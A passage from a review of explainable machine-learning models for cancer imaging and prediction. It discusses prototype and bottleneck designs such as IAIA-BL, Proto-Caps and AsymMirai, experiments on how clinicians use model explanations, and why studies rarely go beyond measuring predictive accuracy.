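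Some researchers would tolerate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that limiting the second step to the named findings can make its predictions much less accurate. That is a reasonable argument for leakage in a model that only has to be accurate, but a doctor who wants to check the reasons gains little from accuracy that comes from information she can't see or correct.

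Names can also be wrong when researchers attach them to parts of an existing network. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) searched a pretrained mammography model for units that respond to masses and suspicious calcifications. Some of these units responded to the correct area of the image, but others responded to the background.

Some "concepts" have no clinical name. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Medical Image Classification*, Khatri, Yin and Deogun (2024) sorted tissue images into groups that share features from a CNN and called each group a concept. A pathologist can read the resulting rules, such as "features a and b mean malignant", but cannot check them against the tissue.

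### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the similarities. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one that classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated.

Its convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 14 × 14 squares, each described by 512 numbers. A prototype is one such square from a training image. The network calculates the squared distance, d, between the prototype's numbers and those of each square in the new image, and converts it into a similarity:

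s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The similarity is high when the distance is small and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The network then averages the nine best matches for each prototype.

Suppose a simplified network has three prototypes and only two margin types, and the nine best matches for each prototype are all at the same distance:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
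|---|---|---|
| Spiculated, first example | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Spiculated, second example | 1 | 0.69 |
| Circumscribed | 4 | 0.22 |

If each similarity adds to its own type's score and subtracts from the other's, the spiculated score is 1.10 + 0.69 − 0.22 = 1.57 and the circumscribed score is −1.57. These scores give a 96% probability that the margin is spiculated. The doctor can see the three stored examples and how much each contributed. In IAIA-BL, a short formula then computes the risk of cancer from the margin scores alone, so the margin also serves as a bottleneck.

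| AUC | IAIA-BL | Unconstrained network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type | 0.951 | 0.947 | Not tested |
| Malignancy | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Barnett and colleagues tested the model on a small set of 78 images. They had 1,136 images from 484 patients but excluded more than half because the margins were obscured or of a rare type. The 95% range for the model's malignancy AUC is 0.74 to 0.94, so the comparison with the unconstrained network is inconclusive. The radiologists also had more information than the model.

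Barnett and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help radiologists. They acknowledge that a change in predicted risk from 95% to 5% would not alter a patient's care, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with a risk above 2%. The correction in the first example, from 80% to 21%, would not have changed the recommendation either.

#### What "similar" means

An earlier prototype design, ProtoPNet, often matched the wrong part of the mammogram. Only 51% of the area it matched most strongly lay within the mass. For IAIA-BL, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and training penalised matches elsewhere. This raised the share within the mass to 94%, but only 41% of the area lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

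In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to make the matches more precise by using smaller squares. The margin AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88, and prototypes for indistinct margins often matched tissue outside the mass.

Barnett and colleagues state that the explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. This is true of the arithmetic, because the similarities determine the score. But two patches count as similar if their sets of 512 unnamed numbers are close. That can happen because both patches contain fine spikes, both are bright or both came from the same machine. A radiologist who sees spikes in both will probably assume that the spikes produced the match. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, make this criticism of ordinary prototype networks, which can show which examples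 resemble an image but not why.

### Lung nodules with an example for each finding

Gallée, Beer and Götz designed Proto-Caps, which stores separate examples for each of eight findings. A radiologist sees one past nodule that illustrates the predicted margin, another that illustrates the predicted texture, and so on. If the example for spiculation looks nothing like the patient's nodule, the radiologist has reason to doubt the prediction.

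The model came within one point of radiologists' average malignancy rating, on a five-point scale, in 93.0% of cases. Published figures for networks without explanations ranged from 77.0% to 92.3%. A better comparison is the same network trained without labelled findings, which reached 92.4%, so adding explanations did not reduce accuracy. But the measure is lenient, because an answer of 3, which means "indeterminate", counts as correct for a nodule rated 4. The test also left out nodules with an average rating of 3 and compared the model with radiologists' opinions rather than biopsy results.

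Labelling the findings takes a lot of expert time. Proto-Caps learned from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule on all eight findings. Tushar and colleagues trained their formulas on the same collection, and *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025) also used it. Researchers working on another cancer may have to collect such ratings first.

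These models might not need many labelled findings. With labelled findings for only a tenth of the nodules, Proto-Caps still reached 92.4% and predicted the findings about as well as before. *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (2025) trains an image generator on as few as 20 annotated nodules and uses it to produce labelled synthetic nodules.

#### A test with six radiologists

Proto-Caps is also one of the few such models that researchers have tested with doctors. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) gave six radiologists 36 nodules to assess. The radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating for a third of the nodules, the rating and scores for the findings for another third, and the rating, scores and stored examples for the rest. The model was wrong in half the cases, far more often than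 in normal use.

When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with the full explanation than with the rating alone, and they tended to be more confident in the wrong answer. Even so, five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the examples.

The study had few radiologists and only 12 nodules in each condition, so differences between the nodules could explain part of the result. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of the full scan, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. Still, the study does not support the hope that doctors will use mismatched examples to catch the model's mistakes.

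### AsymMirai: a score from one comparison

Mirai is a network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from the four standard views of a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients. It combines two complex networks, a CNN and a transformer, and nobody can trace how it reaches its predictions.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, gave Mirai mirrored images, so that a patient's two breasts looked identical. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained a lesion that needed attention. Its predictions therefore depended heavily on differences between the breasts.

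AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional layers but replaces the transformer with a comparison of the left and right breasts. It measures how much their features differ at each location, finds the small window with the largest difference in each of two views, and averages the two differences to get the risk score. The software draws the windows on the mammogram, so a doctor can see which tissue produced the score.

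The study included 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients in the Emory breast imaging dataset. The main results come from a validation group of 16,314 patients, fewer of whom had long enough follow-up for the later years:

| Risk period | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

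Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but all three differences are statistically significant. At five years, AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance. The one-year figures are hard to interpret because some of the cancers may already have been present.

The paper also reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue in successive mammograms. This result needs confirmation in other patients, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the cut-off for "nearly the same" after seeing how it affected the results. The group also had few cancers, and its five-year AUC of 0.88 is based on only five cases.

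The windows are most useful for spotting errors. For one 73-year-old woman, AsymMirai predicted a high risk because one breast was badly positioned in the image. A radiologist could see that from the window and disregard the score. Mirai also put her in the top fifth for risk, but its output did not show the positioning problem.

AsymMirai only partly explains Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for only about half of the variation in Mirai's predictions. Like a heat map, AsymMirai's window shows a doctor where to look but not which property of the tissue the model measured.

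Because AsymMirai reuses Mirai's layers, it may also inherit Mirai's weaknesses. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, and Mirai's were 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to Mirai's training data, of which less than 4% came from African American patients. Mirai's performance also varies between countries. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81 in test groups from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, but *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports only 0.63 in Mexican women. Even if AsymMirai's score is easy to inspect, a hospital would need to test the model on its own patients before using it.

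## What happens when doctors are shown explanations

The six radiologists who tried out Proto-Caps were more accurate with its explanations when the model was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Larger experiments show how far that pattern holds. They measure four outcomes, which can move in different directions:

- Accuracy is how often the doctor's final answer is correct.
- Confidence is how sure the doctor feels about that answer.
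- Trust is how much the doctor relies on the software, or claims to.
- The ability to reject wrong advice is how often the doctor gets the right answer when the software did not.

An explanation that persuaded doctors to accept a model's every suggestion would raise their trust in the model. If the model were good, their accuracy would probably rise too, but they would no longer catch any of its mistakes.

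### Probabilities and similar pictures

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison of numbers with pictures. Its 302 participants, from 41 countries, included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. They looked at images of pigmented skin lesions and chose among seven diagnoses, such as melanoma or a harmless mole. They answered first without help, then saw one kind of help and could change their answer. A single CNN supplied all the help except the votes of earlier participants.

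| Help | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| One probability, that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Votes of 511 earlier participants for each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

The similar images took more than three times as long to use as the seven probabilities, and they did not improve accuracy. Participants enlarged few of them, and fewer as the test went on. Each image came with a diagnosis, but participants had to decide which images really resembled the new lesion and what that implied about its diagnosis. The seven probabilities required much less work because the largest one directly indicated a diagnosis.

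The simplest output, a single probability of malignancy, did not help either, because it can't show which malignant diagnosis to choose. It might have been more useful to a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. Tschandl and colleagues also tried only one way of presenting similar images and expect that others could work better.

Tschandl and colleagues then tested what happens when the software is wrong. For 155 participants, they swapped the seven probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis had the highest one. These participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with the real probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the altered ones. The most experienced group was also vulnerable. The altered probabilities contained no hint that anything was wrong, and the study left open whether an explanation would have protected the participants.

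### What an explanation adds to a prediction

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to show doctors the same prediction with and without it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) did this with 116 clinicians, who had to distinguish melanomas from moles. The clinicians worked alone in the first stage and saw the software's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw a written list of the features the software had detected, such as grey patterns, with outlines showing where each was. The software diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two such features, so it works much like a concept bottleneck.

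Chanda and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly. It was 66.2% when the clinicians worked alone.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Average confidence score | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust score | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the software when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

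The small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Confidence and trust both rose significantly. Agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, but this may also be due to chance (the 95% range for the change is −1.2 to 10.9 points). These results don't suggest that the explanations helped clinicians reject bad advice.

The average scores for confidence and trust rose by only about 3.5%, although the paper reports gains of 12% and 18%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that counts a rise from 4 to 8 as +100% but a fall from 8 to 4 as only −50%. Familiarity alone might also have made the clinicians more confident, because they saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged with the software's help.

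*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later experiment in which 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Seeing explanations with the AI's diagnosis raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist.

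Results for other kinds of images are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

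The best result for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explained predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw unexplained ones. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists wrongly flagged about 32% of clear X-rays without explanations and 23% with them. In cancer care that would be worthwhile, since a false alarm can lead to more scans or a biopsy.

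### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

One argument for heat maps is that a doctor who sees a model relying on the wrong part of an image will discount its prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment, which was not about cancer, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

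Some of the predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how that changed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

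The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95% range for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even with the maps, participants did much worse with the biased models than without AI. If unexplained predictions had these effects in a hospital, they would lower average accuracy when more than about one in five patients received biased advice.

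This test should have favoured heat maps. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. The version of the article published by e-HAIL, a health AI group at the university, includes an X-ray from a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map revealed the model's fault by clearly highlighting areas outside the lungs, yet some participants still diagnosed pneumonia. The participants were hospital generalists, and radiologists might have done better.

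#### Boxes and typical examples

The type of explanation also affects how readily doctors follow advice. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly mattered. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, similar to the explanations a prototype network produces. Most of the diagnoses, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib, were unrelated to cancer.

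| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

When the advice was correct, boxes worked better than the other type of explanation. When it was wrong, most physicians gave the wrong answer with either type, and the difference was not significant. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct, which the researchers interpret as relying on the advice without checking it. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how confident physicians were or how useful they found the advice, so surveying them about either would not have revealed the effect.

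The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. It therefore shows that boxes are better than typical examples when the advice is correct, but not that either is better than no explanation.

#### Looking at an explanation and using it

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking to study how 19 intensive care physicians responded to safe and unsafe treatment recommendations in simulations. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, which suggests that they noticed something odd. But they did not spend noticeably more time on any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. There was also no correlation between how useful they said the explanations were and how long they looked at them.

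Doctors may miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. In a project on whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, clinicians compared a Bayesian network to SHAP explanations and to explanations drawn as trees. Orlowska reports in a thesis on the project that the clinicians followed 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. They therefore followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a paper on the same comparison, involved only 10 clinicians.

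Some recent evidence suggests that explanations can worsen clinicians' performance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on research published in *Nature Medicine* in August. Clinicians resisted incorrect advice better, and performed best overall, when they saw only the AI's prediction. People also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. One precaution would be to have doctors record a provisional diagnosis before the software shows them anything.

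The format of a language model's explanation also affects radiologists' diagnoses. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, though more familiar in medicine, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may give radiologists more claims to check against the scan, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

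### Rejecting advice that is correct

Doctors also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* on bleeding in the brain, which is again not a cancer task. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each read 50 head CT scans without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

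Rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, makes this its main conclusion. But this may be partly because the AI was usually right. Among 50 scans, it would be right on 40 and wrong on 10. If a doctor rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice, she would make six errors of the first kind and four of the second. She would still be far more likely to make an error on a scan where the AI was wrong than on one where it was right.

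The trial supports explained AI, though less directly than the title of Yesil's article implies. When the explained advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. For a doctor who is normally right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. This comparison leaves out cases where the AI was wrong. It also measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation, so it can't show whether the marks on the scan improved accuracy. Participants rated the marked scans as more useful than predictions alone, but the marks did not save significant time compared with working unaided.

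In the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians may also have gained less from the software than they could have. The software had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images, while the clinicians using it averaged 73%. If the two sets of images were equally hard, the average clinician would have done better by copying the software's answers. The explanations did little to narrow that gap.

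### What doctors accept and what they prefer

Doctors are more willing to act on a prediction when it is explained in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before surgery. The task did not concern cancer. Each clinician made a decision, saw the software's recommendation and then decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation.

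The researchers measured the weight each clinician gave to the advice. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored it, and 1 means the clinician adopted it completely. If a clinician planned to order two units of blood, the software recommended four, and the clinician then ordered three, the weight would be 0.5.

| Clinicians | Recommendation only | With SHAP chart | With SHAP chart and clinical explanation |
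|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Average trust and ease-of-use scores rose in the same order. Senior doctors (faculty) changed most, from largely ignoring the bare recommendation to mostly following the fully explained one. Clinicians in surgical departments changed least, from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps they had firmer views about blood for surgery.

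The weight of advice measures how far clinicians move towards a recommendation, whether or not it is correct. The experiment also had no condition with the clinical explanation but no SHAP chart, so the explanation might have worked just as well on its own.

#### Trust

Explanations do not always increase doctors' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were linked to higher trust in four of seven imaging studies, had little or no effect in two and had no clear result in one. In one of the studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. These answers are a poor guide to safety because higher trust is useful only when the model's advice is good.

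Trust may also depend on whether the clinician already agrees with the software's diagnosis. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the average trust score was 7.6 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. When they agreed, trust was very slightly higher if the software listed the same features they had noticed (correlation 0.087). Telling clinicians that the software's diagnosis was uncertain made no difference to their trust.

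In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used three types of explanation for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. The first helped them check individual lesions but did not explain the overall stage. The second followed clinical reasoning and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort. The third, an abstract display, often undermined trust. These findings come from interviews, so they describe the radiologists' opinions of the explanations, not how accurately they staged patients.

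#### Preferences

Doctors want different explanations for different patients. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study in cardiology, most clinicians liked SHAP for a quick overview. For uncertain cases they wanted counterfactuals, which show what would have to be different for the prediction to change. A counterfactual for the patient with colon cancer might be "without nerve invasion, the predicted risk would be 27% instead of 37%". Eight interviewees wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and counterfactuals when the doctor clicks for them.

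Patients may find counterfactuals more satisfying than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. This preference is risky because people can easily take a counterfactual as advice, even though the model has learned only associations.

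A preference for an explanation's format can also be mistaken for a preference for its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, using members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 shown as text over SHAP shown as a chart. Participants seem to have preferred text, whichever method produced it.

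### Why the results differ

An experiment's result can depend on how often the software is right. Suppose an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow advice, so that their accuracy rises by 5 points when the advice is right and falls by 5 when it is wrong. If the software is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises overall accuracy by 4 points. If it is right half the time, as in the tests of Proto-Caps and the COVID-19 model, the gain is zero. Researchers need plenty of wrong cases to study how doctors handle them, but doctors' average accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to their accuracy in normal use.

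Expertise also matters, but its effect depends on what the software shows. In the skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained when they had been unsure, but not when they had been confident (a change of −0.7 points). The researchers treated a quick first answer as a sign of confidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a chest X-ray study that similarly suggested doctors outside radiology were likely to benefit most.

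Explanations may instead help experts more than novices. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely did such examinations did best with the diagnosis alone. This may be because novices mainly need the answer, while experts can judge whether the reasons are sound, but a correlation that weak needs confirming. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the effect of expertise also depended on the confidence the tool displayed. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if that confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high.

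The choice of comparison can make an explanation look much better than it is. Clinicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were 7 points more accurate with explained AI diagnoses than without any AI, but they had already gained about 6 of those points when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone. If the study had compared only the first and last stages, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the explanations.

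Nearly all these experiments also used selected cases on a screen, so mistakes could not harm patients. Real cases are often messier. The CNN that Tschandl and colleagues used gave the correct specific diagnosis for 76.2% of its usual test images but only 53.9% of photographs taken by patients. Doctors may also behave differently when their choice affects a patient, as in the Toronto study of radiotherapy plans. In a working clinic, they might examine explanations more closely or skip them for lack of time.

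There is too little reliable evidence to settle these questions. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, found that only 3 of 68 studies of "transparent" imaging models had tested them with the intended users. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers more recent work but rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of the eight, a randomised comparison of three types of explanation, had 118 participants who were not medical experts. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but this result may not carry over to doctors.

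### Pictures compared with numbers

None of these experiments directly tested the survey's claim that image processing makes some models easier to understand than raw numbers. The closest is the skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which a set of numbers improved accuracy but similar pictures did not. The study measured whether participants reached the right diagnosis, not whether they understood the network, but its result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that doctors find pictures easier to use.

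How much work the display leaves to the reader seems to matter more. Boxes on chest X-rays worked better than typical examples, although both are pictures. A box marks a place the physician can examine at once, while the physician has to compare an example with the whole X-ray. Similar images of skin lesions posed the same problem. The heat maps in the Michigan experiment required a further step, because the clinician had to realise that highlighted bone was a reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia.

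Developers rely heavily on pictures to explain a model's output. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and explanations in dermatologists' own terms in only eight. Chanda and colleagues tested software that combined the two, showing clinicians both the name of a feature and where it was, but it did not significantly improve accuracy.

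A heat map can still be useful if someone else interprets it first. Tschandl and colleagues noticed from Grad-CAM maps that their network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long-term sun damage. The skin around these growths is always sun-damaged, but people tend to look only at the growth. The researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage. The share of actinic keratosis cases the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and they didn't need the network or its heat maps to make these diagnoses.

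## Why studies stop at the prediction

Most machine-learning studies in cancer care end once the researchers have measured how well the model predicts. Few show the model to a doctor, with or without an explanation. Several reviews document what researchers do at each stage of a study but little about why, so some of the causes below are inferences.

### From dataset to publication

A typical study uses existing data. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression in cancer, heart disease and other areas of medicine, and 64 of them (90%) used existing data. Registries were the most common data source among the 62 cancer papers from 2019 that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed.

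A researcher can build a model from a registry or old hospital records without deciding who will use it or when in a patient's care. The colon cancer model by Wei and colleagues, for example, requires the number of chemotherapy cycles, which an oncologist planning treatment cannot know yet. For 61 of the 152 models in the 2019 papers (40%), it was unclear whether the inputs would be available when a doctor needed the prediction. Existing data probably make such oversights easier, but none of these reviews tested whether researchers who collect new data explain their models more often.

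Most papers name a user, at least in general terms. The intended user was unclear in 19 of the 62 cancer papers (31%). Chen and colleagues found the same share in their review of imaging studies, where 21 of 68 papers neither named nor implied a user and the rest were aimed at clinicians. But "clinicians" is a vague description, because a surgeon choosing an operation and a family doctor deciding on a referral need different things from a model.

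Researchers rarely find out what doctors need. None of the 68 imaging papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed described research with users before the model was built, even though all 68 aimed to make their models transparent. Studies without that aim probably did no better. Nearly half the papers (33) came from teams that included clinicians, but this made little difference to the design. Of these, 39% drew on clinical knowledge such as diagnostic guidelines, compared with 44% of the others. Perhaps the clinicians mainly supplied images and diagnoses. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians are hard to recruit for repeated tests and that engineers lack training in studying users. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not measure either.

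Researchers next train several models and choose the best one. Of the 30 cancer papers that named a best model, 28 chose it by performance and only one by simplicity (see the section on prevalence). This is probably because software calculates an AUC in seconds and AUCs are easy to compare, whereas readability has no agreed measure and testing it properly requires an experiment with doctors.

The winning model's lead may also be too small to mean anything. When the 2019 papers tested a model on separate patients, the typical test group had about 550 people, of whom 50 had the predicted event. At that size, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.80 runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 could still easily be due to chance. Researchers who choose a random forest over a regression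 because of such a lead get a model that is harder to read and may not predict any better.

In 48 of the 62 cancer papers, the researchers developed a model but did not test it on separate patients, and fewer than half of the 62 presented a model in a form that anyone could use. Academic incentives probably play a part, since a new model is enough for a publication, while a working tool needs software, maintenance and often regulatory approval. The reviews did not test this explanation. Even among the 68 imaging papers that aimed at transparency, nine did not discuss it when they evaluated the model, while 62 reported how well the model performed its task.

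### Training, effort and profit

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives several reasons why readable models are not built more often. Researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, standard software offers little help with such methods, and many researchers never try to build a readable model because they assume it would be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, states that most people who use machine learning do not attempt an interpretable model.

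These are the impressions of an expert who develops interpretable methods, not survey results, and medical studies do not fit the stronger claim well. Classification trees were the most common machine-learning method in the review by Christodoulou and colleagues (30 of 71 studies) and the most common type of model in the 2019 cancer papers. Medical researchers often build a readable model but then recommend a different one.

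Building a good readable model does take more work. An ordinary tree algorithm picks one question at a time and never goes back, so it may use 200 conditions where five would do. Rudin describes an alternative, which is to search for the model with the lowest value of:

share of patients misclassified + λ × size of the model

For a tree, the size can be the number of final groups. The number λ is the accuracy a researcher will give up to remove one group. Suppose a tree with five groups misclassifies 18% of patients and one with 12 groups misclassifies 15%. If λ is 0.01, the small tree scores 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 and the large one 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27, so the small tree has the better (lower) score. If λ is 0.001, the scores are 0.185 and 0.162, and the large tree is better. Someone who knows the clinical setting has to judge how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree. The search for the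 best tree can also be extremely slow.

One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand. Newer algorithms can solve some of these problems in minutes, so computing time is a weaker reason not to build such scores than it used to be. But adding SHAP to a finished random forest is even easier, which may be why recent cancer papers often rank a model's inputs but rarely offer a model that a doctor could read.

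Profit is another possible cause. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could work out the answer on paper. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The same motive could affect companies that sell cancer software, but it explains less about academic papers, most of which do not lead to a product.

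### Whether readable models are less accurate

Christodoulou and colleagues found 282 comparisons of AUC between logistic regression and machine learning. They rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias if it passed five checks, such as whether both models had the same inputs and whether the researchers had tested them properly. They averaged the differences in AUC on the logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The last column of the table converts their results into the AUC that machine learning would reach where logistic regression reaches 0.75.

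| Comparisons | Number | Difference in logit (95% range) | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

Machine learning had no advantage on average in the fairer comparisons, and its apparent superiority came from the less fair ones. For example, a random forest's AUC will look too high if researchers adjust its settings using the same patients they later test it on. The range for the fairer comparisons still allows a real difference of about 0.03 in AUC in either direction, which could matter for some decisions.

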